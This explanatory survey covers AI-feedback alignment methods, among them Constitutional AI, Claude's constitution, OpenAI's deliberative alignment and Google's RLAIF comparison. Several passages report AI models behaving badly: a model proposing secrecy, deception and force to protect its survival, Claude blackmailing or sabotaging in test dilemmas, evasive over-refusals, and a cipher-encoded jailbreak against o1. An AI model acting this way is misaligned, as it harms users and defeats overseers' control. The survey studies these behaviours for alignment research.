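The answers were also much less evasive. The new model answered the question about women's careers by recommending whatever career a woman is passionate about and naming several fields. When a user asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the older assistant refused to respond, but the new one discussed racial bias in policing and sentencing.

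Too much training produced new faults. Some models became overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrase to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked about white superiority, a model firmly rejected racism, then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. In another sample answer, the model responded to a racist question about Asians by urging the user to become an equal opportunity employer and to consider therapy, although the user had not mentioned a business or any distress.

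Policy training had probably magnified a slight bias in the judge towards warm or disapproving language. The team responded by rewriting some of the principles, and three of the 16 comparison principles now warn against answers that are preachy, accusatory, condescending or overly reactive. From reading samples, the researchers thought this improved the model's behaviour, but they did not measure the improvement. They also found that drawing from 16 principles gave more robust reward scores than using one principle throughout.

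### An unequal comparison with human labels

The crowdworker results don't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the two kinds of label had different aims.

The human harm labels came from the earlier project, when Anthropic had asked raters to pick the more harmless answer. A canned refusal is a safe choice under that instruction. (The researchers mention another possible cause, that raters in those conversations may have picked the more harmful answer at each step.) For the new tests, the team told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The human-label model was therefore penalised for the evasive answers it had learned to give. The team wrote the judge's principles for the new project, and some of them favoured thoughtful and friendly answers.

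Evasion alone could produce a large difference in ratings. If two models are equally safe but one gives a canned refusal in 40% of conversations, loses all of those and wins half of the rest, it wins 30% overall, which puts it about 147 Elo points behind. The raters had also changed. Most of the old labels came from workers on Upwork and MTurk, while workers from Surge AI did the new tests.

Another measurement supports this explanation. The team trained a model to predict the harmfulness score, from 0 to 4, that people would give a conversation, and used it to score answers to 64 attack prompts. By this measure, the human-label model and the models trained on AI labels all became less harmful during training. In the crowdworker comparisons, however, the human-label model's harmlessness rating fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive. They also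 warn that the 0-to-4 scores may be poorly calibrated, since people use such scales differently.

The experiment shows that a judge with written principles can make a helpful-only model much less harmful without human harm labels. It doesn't show whether people given equally good instructions would have done better or worse, and testing that would require new human labels. Google researchers made the first direct comparison of human and AI labels in 2023.

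The mismatch is also evidence for one of the method's main advantages, which is that principles are easier to update than human labels. Anthropic had changed its mind about evasion, and it could immediately put the new view into the principles and the instructions for test raters. But its human labels still reflected the old view, and the team trained its baseline on them anyway. Changing a principle means editing a sentence and running the judge again on the same pairs. At the prices Lambert gives for 2026, relabeling all 182,831 pairs would cost at least about $183,000 with human labelers and less than $2,000 with a model.

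New instructions for human raters and new principles for an AI judge can both fail if they aren't interpreted as the writer intended. Human raters may ask what an instruction means or complain that it makes no sense. An AI judge returns a probability for every pair regardless, so someone still has to read a sample of its labels or of the trained model's answers. The Anthropic team noticed the stock phrases this way.

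### Short principles and detailed ones

Principles are easy to rewrite, so it matters how much detail they need. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a judge could work from little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity.

They were interested in subtler problems than toxic language, such as a model's stated desire for power. One helpful-only model, when a user asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, listed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. (The researchers studied what models write, and did not assume that the models want anything.)

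The team trained several reward models with 175 billion parameters. They trained one on labels based on detailed principles, four for each of five traits: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on a personal identity. They trained another on the same questions and pairs of answers, but with labels based on nine general principles, all variations on what is good for humanity. Any difference between these two models must come from the wording of the principles. A further model combined the general principles with 97,706 more varied questions.

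The tests used nine sets of questions about these and related traits. One question asks whether the model would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. The reward model passes if it scores "No" above "Yes". On some traits, the general principles did nearly as well as the detailed ones. The general principles did worst on claims to a personal identity, where the reward models chose the safer answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It isn't obvious what an AI's claim to an identity has to do with the good of humanity, so the principle gave the judge little guidance.

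The general principles did better on ordinary harm. The researchers tested reward models on 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful one. Reward models based on the general principles predicted those choices more accurately than either the one based on detailed principles about the five traits or one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found an assistant trained with a reward model based on the general principles almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with explicit principles about harm.

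For the subtler traits, the general principles seemed to work only in the 175-billion-parameter reward model, and results improved sharply between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. These models date from 2023, so the threshold is weak evidence about current ones.

A short principle leaves the difficult decisions to the judge, which Kundu and colleagues consider a significant drawback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares such constitutions with law, says that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data and may favour the views that are most common there. That systematic error would be hard to correct because no specific wording would be responsible for it, whereas if a detailed principle makes a judge too harsh, its author can find the wording and change it.

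Long lists are weak in a different way because their principles overlap. *C3AI* (2025) reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training a model, and four of those 15 still concerned cultural sensitivity.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long essay addressed mainly to its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains most of what it asks for and keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It argues that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the user, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. The 2022 model that suggested therapy in reply to a racist question had a similar habit.

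According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude also uses the essay to produce training data that can help train later versions of Claude. This data includes documents that teach the essay's contents, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Both parts of the 2022 method therefore survive in some form, since models still write better answers and compare answers. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its comparisons now comes from models.

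In 2022 the judge model used one randomly chosen principle at a time. Amanda Askell, the essay's primary author, told Lawfare that the model can now use the full document both when it writes examples for supervised training and during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trains models on a written policy, but with a different procedure.

Early results look good. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes a test in which researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules. Newer models, trained with the constitution, were much less likely to break these rules than older ones. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constitution.

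Anthropic's own experiments better isolate the effect of the text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving as an agent in fictional dilemmas, where it could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

Training on about 10,000 examples in which Claude had behaved well in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. This method, context distillation with a filter for bad answers, lowered the rate to about 3%. Claude more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice in the new examples, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just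 ignored the chance to misbehave.

A smaller set of examples worked at least as well, even though it looked less like the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude drafts an answer, rereads it alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrites it to fit. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of cases, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting. The rewriting is the revision step from 2022, but with a section of an essay in place of a one-sentence request. The experiment had no group trained on answers written or corrected by people, so it doesn't show how the result compares with human work.

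The choice of judge also mattered in these experiments. Besides removing bad examples with a prompted language model, Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples by their scores from the reward model that Anthropic was using for RLHF. The results were worse than the 15% from the simpler filter. The researchers believe that this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such a dilemma. Most of Claude's harmlessness training until then had been ordinary chat.

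## Deliberative alignment: a written policy distilled and then enforced by a judge

Meta used context distillation to train the chat versions of Llama 2, the open model it released in 2023. Its annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the team put a short instruction, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", in front of each prompt and let the model answer. The team used templates to vary the instruction with adjectives such as "respectful" and "wise". It then removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on its own safer answers.

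The annotators had also sorted the prompts by type of risk, which allowed more specific instructions. For misinformation, the instruction was to refute the false claim, give evidence and point to other sources. Specific instructions raised the safety scores more than general ones did.

Distillation also caused needless refusals on harmless prompts, so Meta restricted it to hostile ones. Even there, it could make a good answer worse, because the model gave the instruction too much weight and fell back on vague warnings. Meta therefore used a reward model trained on human comparisons of safety to score the answers written with and without the instruction, and kept the distilled answer only if it scored higher.

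The filter made distillation depend on human labels again, since its reward model was trained on annotators' choices of the safest among several answers to each prompt. The filter also guarantees that the average reward score can't fall, even where the reward model is wrong, because it always keeps the higher-scoring of two answers. Human raters later checked the finished chat models on about 2,000 hostile prompts, but that tested all of Meta's safety training, not distillation alone.

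### Learning the rules and then working without them

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) replaces the one-line instruction in Meta's method with detailed safety rules, which OpenAI calls a specification. It also replaces Meta's reward model, which was fitted to human labels, with a judge that reads the specification. OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models, including o1, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

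OpenAI blames many safety failures on earlier training methods that made models respond immediately, even to borderline requests, and infer the rules from labelled examples. In OpenAI's view, models trained with Constitutional AI still have to infer the rules, because the judge reads the principles but the model being trained receives only the resulting labels.

Deliberative alignment has five steps:

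1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Each safety-related prompt has a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour. The training program puts the specification for that category in the system prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
3. A judge that also has the specification scores the results, and the program discards the poor ones.
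4. The program removes the specification and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, chains of thought and answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts without the specification. The judge still has it, and supplies the reward.

Steps 2 and 4 together are context distillation, because the teacher writes answers with the specification in context and the student trains on them without it. The student learns from complete written examples, though, rather than from the teacher's next-token probabilities. The filter in step 3 and the reward in step 5 are AI feedback.

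Snell and colleagues discarded the teacher's reasoning so that the student would learn to answer directly, but OpenAI keeps the reasoning because it contains the rules. A model trained only on the final answers might learn to refuse a request without learning which rule the request breaks. OpenAI also removes the category label before training, so the model has to learn which rules apply to a request as well as what they say.

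In OpenAI's published example, a user asks how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The user writes the question in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded version. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question and notes that running such a site may be legal but hiding from the police suggests a crime. It then recalls the rule against helping people break the law and refuses.

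### When the judge misreads the rules

The judge has the text of the rules, so it can catch errors in the model's recall of them. It is much less likely to catch a misreading that it shares with the model that wrote the examples.

Suppose 10 of every 100 examples break the rules, and the judge catches 90% of them without rejecting any good examples. One violation remains among 91 examples, or 1.1%. Suppose instead that half of the violations come from a sentence in the policy that the judge misreads in the same way as the model. If the judge passes all five of those and still catches 90% of the others, 5.8% of the remaining examples break the rules, and reinforcement learning then rewards the same misreading.

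*On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader version of this objection. Models write and judge the examples, and people check the outputs only after training, so an early mistake could become entrenched and grow. The author expects the human checks to catch roughly the problems that existing methods already catch. The author considers deliberative alignment an excellent way to reduce errors in a model whose aims are already sound, but thinks it would only help a model with bad aims pursue them more effectively. The essay also argues that rules about content would prevent deception only when the deception happened to break one of them.

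Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, who introduced the method, concede part of this. In their paper's discussion, which *LLMs之o3* reprints with a Chinese translation, they warn that more capable models could develop goals that their developers never intended. The disagreement is mostly about how widely the method will work. The essay's author accepts that it works for the narrower job of getting a model to follow content rules, which is all the published tests cover.

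### Refusals, over-refusals and the contribution of each stage

OpenAI tested o1 on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound harmful. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, and OpenAI combined them with jailbreaks, meaning wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The harmless requests came from XSTest. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on StrongREJECT but fails XSTest.

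OpenAI reports that o1 combined refusing jailbreak prompts with answering benign ones better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. o1 also saturated many of the company's hardest safety tests, and its training generalized to unfamiliar kinds of request.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the specification. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 reasons at length before answering, and that alone could help it recognize many jailbreaks. The LessWrong essay notes that o1 did somewhat better when it had more time to reason, and that the jailbreaks were designed to fool models that answer immediately, so attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

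OpenAI also ran experiments that removed parts of the training. Guan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the filtered examples gives the model a strong starting point, and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning about safety. Both stages seem to help, though this summary doesn't include measurements of how much each one adds.

Evidence from Google suggests that the fine-tuning stage can produce most of a model's safety behavior. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* tested the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after supervised fine-tuning only. Their safety results were very similar to those of the production models, which surprised the researchers. Gemini's fine-tuning data differs from OpenAI's, so o1 might have shown a different pattern.

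Developers can also teach a specification before fine-tuning begins. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the documents. This suggests that examples alone can support more than one interpretation, which strengthens OpenAI's case for also teaching the specification itself.

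### The same recipe with open models

Outside researchers have tried the recipe on smaller open models, with weaker results. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications for twelve hazard categories. Their models reasoned about harmful requests given the relevant specification, GPT-4o filtered the results, and the team fine-tuned on the 500 remaining examples. This comparison did not include reinforcement learning.

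The team trained other copies either on plain refusals or on reasoning that started from a short, general rule and some examples. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the request. PAP uses persuasion, here by misrepresenting the request's purpose.

| Training examples | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
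|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Plain refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Training on detailed rules lowered the success rate by only 4 to 9 points, and training on cases lowered it more in every column. Training on plain refusals gave the lowest rate in three of the four columns, but it also made the models much less willing to answer harmless requests.

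Jin and colleagues think that long lists of rules encourage models to match a request against the list. Their example is an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts. A rule against writing cyberattacks would block this, but a few precedents might show the model that the setting matters.

Putting the detailed rules in the prompt did not help much either. They raised the PAIR attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B from 44% to 78%, though they lowered it from 84% to 56% for Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model. Llama still benefited from training on answers written under those rules. Without an attack, it complied with only about 3% of harmful requests when the rules were in its prompt, so most of its answers to such requests were probably good. The filter could also remove bad examples, so the student trained on better answers than its teacher produced on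 average.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied what remains after this training. OpenAI's model learned from its own prompted answers, but they used separate reasoning models as teachers for six student models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers wrote safer training examples but didn't reliably produce safer students. Small teachers made students less capable. A teacher with 1.5 billion parameters cut the largest student's scores on general tests by about half.

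When a trained student gave a harmful answer, it often gave safe answers to the same prompt on other attempts. The average KL divergence between the trained student and its untrained version was lower on the harmful answers, meaning that the student's word probabilities were closer to what they had been before training.

The researchers used this pattern to build a safeguard. They had the student generate eight answers and picked the one whose internal representation was least similar to the original model's. On three sets of attacks, this reduced the success rate by 28% to 35% on average. It still helped after reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the old behavior either. The safeguard requires extra computing, and it lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%.

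All these student models were small, and most of the models in both studies had little ability to reason before training. The results show that the recipe works better on some models than on others, but they are weak evidence about o1, which could already reason well enough to apply a specification.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used the same recipe for GPT-5 but changed what the judge rewards. o3 had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse, which made its behaviour depend heavily on wording. It gave full instructions when a user asked a technical question about igniting a material common in fireworks, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details.

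Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. One judge scores the answer's safety against the specification and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

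The reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores. A complete answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a curt refusal might score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Both get a reward of 0, whereas averaging would give each 0.5. A safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. A refusal can also get a positive reward if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives. Neither judge scores the chain of thought.

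Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers. The version with the new training was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

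That last gain is less impressive than it sounds, because the grading instructions give a plain refusal a 1 and a response with safety education a 2, so a model can gain a point just by adding advice to its refusals. The safety result is weak for a different reason. The grader checked answers against the same kind of written rules that the training judge used, so a model could improve its score by learning how such judges apply the rules.

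Human reviewers provide a better check because OpenAI didn't show them its rules, so the gains on this test don't depend on a shared reading of those rules. Three to five people compared the two versions' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. The rest were ties.

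The reviewers also rated a third fewer of the new version's answers as clearly unsafe. In a separate test on 620 biology prompts, a model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

### The work left to people

OpenAI claims that the method's safety training needs no human-labelled answers or chains of thought. People still write the specifications, and someone has to collect the prompts and assign each one a safety category. A model can do some of this work. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o assign the categories, a job Meta's annotators had done by hand.

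The specifications are harder to hand over to AI because they contain the decisions about what a model may do. While developing the training for GPT-5, OpenAI changed its rules on illicit behaviour in a way that no judge could have derived from the old text. It replaced a test of whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing with a test of whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. Under the new rules, the model may describe common car theft methods in broad terms.

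Models can help draft the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-4 label content under draft rules and explain where its labels differed from human ones, which exposed ambiguities in the wording. The paper's own method generates the rules automatically, but it still starts from domain descriptions curated by people.

People also check the results. Guan and colleagues argue that human expertise should go into this checking, because as models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their answers. The same shortage will eventually affect the checking, since a reviewer who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't evaluate the judge either.

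OpenAI's later documents suggest that the approach is still in use. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists the new safety training as a feature of every GPT-5 model, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series. Training as a whole still includes human material. OpenAI lists information from human trainers and researchers among the data sources for GPT-5.6, but doesn't specify how much of it concerns safety.

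OpenAI has also extended its written rules well beyond dangerous requests. It describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The Model Spec covers conflicting instructions, honesty, personality and style, and OpenAI now has a set of tests for how well models follow it (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

Other OpenAI research in 2026 rewarded broad traits, such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning, instead of compliance with detailed rules. OpenAI mixed a small amount of this training into a realistic reinforcement-learning run. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, including tests of deception, honesty and flattery.

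However, good scores on deception tests are hard to interpret if the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider this lack of failures alongside the findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated. A judge with the full specification has the same limitation, because it can score only the behaviour it is shown.

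## Google's direct comparison of AI labels with human labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment couldn't separate the effect of AI labels from the effect of new instructions, because its human labels came from an older project with different instructions. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner test. They had a model compare pairs of answers that people had already compared, then trained one policy on the human labels and another on the model's labels. Human raters then compared the two policies.

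The test covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. OpenAI had published 92,000 human comparisons for the summarisation task, and each dialogue task had more than 40,000 from Anthropic. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2 Extra Small, a small Google language model. The main judge was PaLM 2 Large.

### How the judge labelled a pair

For summaries, the judge's prompt explained what coherence, accuracy and coverage mean, then presented a post and two candidate summaries. The labelling program worked in four steps:

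1. It asked the judge which summary was better and why, and the judge wrote a short explanation, 61 tokens long on average.
2. It placed the explanation after the original prompt and added the words "Preferred Summary=".
3. It read the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescaled them to add up to 1.
4. It swapped the two summaries, repeated the process and averaged the results.

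If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second, the label for A is the average, 0.6.

Scoring each pair in both orders matters because the order often determined which summary the model preferred. PaLM 2 Large favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra Small did so in 56%. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes second, summary A gets 0.1 when it is first and 0.9 when it is second, so its average label is 0.5. That label teaches the reward model almost nothing, which is better than teaching it to prefer a position.

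The team still used human labels to choose its prompts, checking the judge's verdicts against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each task. The best prompt for summaries combined detailed instructions with written reasoning. For harmlessness, the best was a short instruction with two worked examples and no reasoning. These prompts raised agreement with people by only one to three percentage points over a bare question, but adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions for summaries lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

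The researchers also tried averaging the judge's probabilities over 16 separate explanations, which might have made the labels less overconfident. Agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, with the largest drop when the sampling was most random.

### What the raters preferred

Three people assessed each example. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked several policies' answers without ties. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each comparison. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

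| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

For harmless dialogue, raters rated each answer separately, because many answers were equally safe. They judged 88% of the answers from the policy trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline.

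In the first two tasks, the differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the labels were equally good. The project used about 2,000 prompts in total for human evaluation, spread over many comparisons. With 500 prompts in one comparison, the margin of error would be about four points either way, so the evaluation could easily miss a real gap of two or three points.

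Length explains part of both trained policies' lead over the baseline. Their summaries averaged 164 characters (AI labels) and 161 characters (human labels), against 132 for the baseline, and raters tend to like longer summaries. Lee and colleagues estimated how often each policy would beat the baseline if the summaries were equally long. The win rates fell to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, which cut the lead by more than half, but the two policies still performed about equally well.

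The 12-point lead in harmless dialogue is harder to explain. Anthropic's raters had marked down the model trained on human labels for evasiveness, but Google's raters judged only harm and would have counted a canned refusal as harmless. The human harm labels may have been noisier than the AI labels. The reward model trained on them predicted held-out human choices only 72.1% of the time, the lowest figure of the three tasks. The harmless rate also does not measure helpfulness, so a policy could raise it by refusing more often.

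Two details complicate the comparison in the table. The team picked the final version of each policy partly by asking a language model which version's answers were better, so the "human" policy also received some AI feedback, which could have narrowed any gap between the two policies. The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, where neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for length.

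### Why imperfect labels were good enough

On summaries, the judge's labels matched the human ones 78.0% of the time with PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% with PaLM 2 Small and 62.7% with PaLM 2 Extra Small. It seems odd that AI labels could differ from the human ones on more than a fifth of the pairs and still produce an equally good policy.

Human disagreement partly explains the mismatch between AI and human labels, since people contradict one another about as often. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI project that collected the summary labels, found that its labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data. Under the simple assumptions that put the InstructGPT labellers' error rate at about 16%, each of these labels has about an 83% chance of being right, so a judge that never made a mistake would match only about 83% of them.

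Lee and colleagues compare their AI judge's 78% agreement with human labels to the 73% to 77% agreement between people, and conclude that the judge does well in absolute terms. This comparison favours the judge. The human figures, 77% between labellers and OpenAI's researchers and 73% among the researchers, come from comparisons between summaries by a single OpenAI model and include judgements made with any level of confidence. Google tested its judge only on pairs where the labeller had been confident, with a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. Such pairs are probably easier. OpenAI set its own cutoffs for high confidence where it expected labellers to match the researchers 80% of the time.

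A fair figure for agreement between humans is therefore probably nearer 80%. Under the same simple assumptions, each person would be right about 89% of the time on these pairs, and PaLM 2 Large about 86%. It was roughly as good as one labeller, but the evidence doesn't show that it was better. OpenAI raised agreement with its researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the majority vote of three labellers instead of relying on one.

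The agreement rate also doesn't reflect the judge's confidence. When the researchers measure agreement, a label of 0.51 counts fully as a preference for A. In training, the same label gives the reward model a target score gap of only 0.04, compared with 2.2 for a label of 0.9. This matters most for the smallest judge, whose preference depended on the order of the responses in 56% of pairs. If its averaged labels matched human preferences on half of those pairs, they must have matched on about 79% of the others. The same calculation gives 84% for PaLM 2 Large. The smallest judge often had no clear preference, so it was confidently wrong much less often than its 62.7% agreement rate suggests.

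That fits the results of training policies on each judge's labels. Raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on the small judge's labels to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels. The difference was not statistically significant.

The reward model can then average out random errors over tens of thousands of pairs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the parity to the consistency of AI labellers, which don't tire or disagree with one another as crowdworkers do. This is plausible, but consistent labellers also repeat their systematic errors. The Google result suggests that on these tasks the AI labeller's systematic errors were either small or shared by the human raters, who therefore couldn't detect them. A liking for longer summaries would be one such shared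 error.

Higher agreement with human choices doesn't reliably lead to a better policy. Reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting held-out human choices in all three tasks. On summaries, they predicted correctly 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for models trained on human labels. Those models had an advantage because their training and test labels came from the same pool of labellers. The final policies still performed equally well.

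Another experiment compared a bare prompt with the detailed one that asked for reasoning. The detailed prompt's labels matched human labels slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them predicted held-out human choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). Raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. With only two policies, this is weak evidence that label agreement predicts policy quality better than reward model accuracy does, but it is a good reason not to choose a judge or a reward model on agreement with humans alone.

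### Bigger judges and direct scores

Later tests on the same three kinds of data suggest that larger judges agree with people more often, up to a point. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, measured how often ten models agreed with people on about 1,000 pairs per task. When the models scored each summary separately, agreement rose from 67.3% to 75.0% between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2, but didn't rise between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The best result on summaries was 79.3%, from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. If human labels are wrong about one time in six, agreement has little room to rise further.

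In the same test, every judge agreed with people more often when it scored answers one at a time than when it compared them. On harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with people 79.1% of the time when scoring single answers and 55.6% when comparing them. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers handled position bias. They measured agreement with the answers in each order and averaged the two rates, so a verdict that changed with the order counted as half right. Google's method of averaging the probabilities from both orders before measuring agreement might have recovered a preference from some of those pairs.

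Google had already used such scores for training, in the variant called direct RLAIF. The judge reads a single answer and a request to rate it from 1 to 10. The program takes the judge's probability for each possible rating and computes the average:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The program rescales this to between −1 and 1, which gives about 0.36, and uses the result as the reward. Averaging gives different scores to answers that would otherwise all get a 7.

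With PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge, raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on its scores to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained on the same judge's comparisons. When the two policies were compared directly, raters preferred the one trained on scores 60% of the time, or an estimated 56% at equal length.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge, so using the judge directly avoids the errors introduced by copying. A reward model also goes stale, because it was trained on the starting model's answers and the policy's answers change during training. A third possible reason, which the experiment doesn't rule out, is that a judge that scores one answer at a time can't be biased by the order of the answers, which had a large effect on this judge's comparisons.

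For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that the policy started from, yet raters preferred the trained policy to that model 66% of the time. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues compare this with the 63% they got using labels from the much larger judge. A model can apparently tell its better answers from its worse ones well enough to improve, at least over a single round of training.

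Direct scoring requires running the judge on every answer the policy generates. A very large judge is more affordable with ordinary RLAIF, because the developer pays for each label only once.

### Price and mixed labels

The estimate that AI labels are more than ten times cheaper than human labels is based on the price of one summary comparison. The model judged each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, using 830 tokens of input and 61 of output each time. PaLM 2 did the labelling, but the estimate used OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4, which came to about $0.06 per comparison. Google's own annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words, and a post with two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost about $0.67. All 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with AI labels and $62,000 with human labels. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the annotators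 and setting up the judge, and it assumes crowdworkers rather than experts.

Google found no improvement in summaries when it added cheap AI labels to existing human ones and trained a reward model on both. The policy trained on the mixture beat the baseline 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time. The difference was not significant, and raters liked the two policies' summaries equally in a direct comparison.

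One likely reason is that the mixture made no distinction between AI and human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correcting for the AI judge's bias gives better results than simple mixing. Lee and colleagues proposed starting with AI labels and refining the policy with human ones, or using far more AI labels than human ones. Other mixtures have since helped, including the one used in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

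The AI labels replaced human labels for the bulk comparison of existing answers. People still wrote the judge's instructions, supplied the labels for choosing among prompts, and did the final evaluation, which was the only way to know that the AI labels were good enough.

### Whether the parity held

Stanford CRFM's *AlpacaFarm* (2023), released a few months before Google's paper, did not find parity between AI and human labels. It prompted models to imitate crowdworkers at about a 45th of the price. When people compared the trained models with an OpenAI model, the policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the best one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the baseline policy won 44%. The AI labels therefore produced about half the improvement that human labels did, though the five-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

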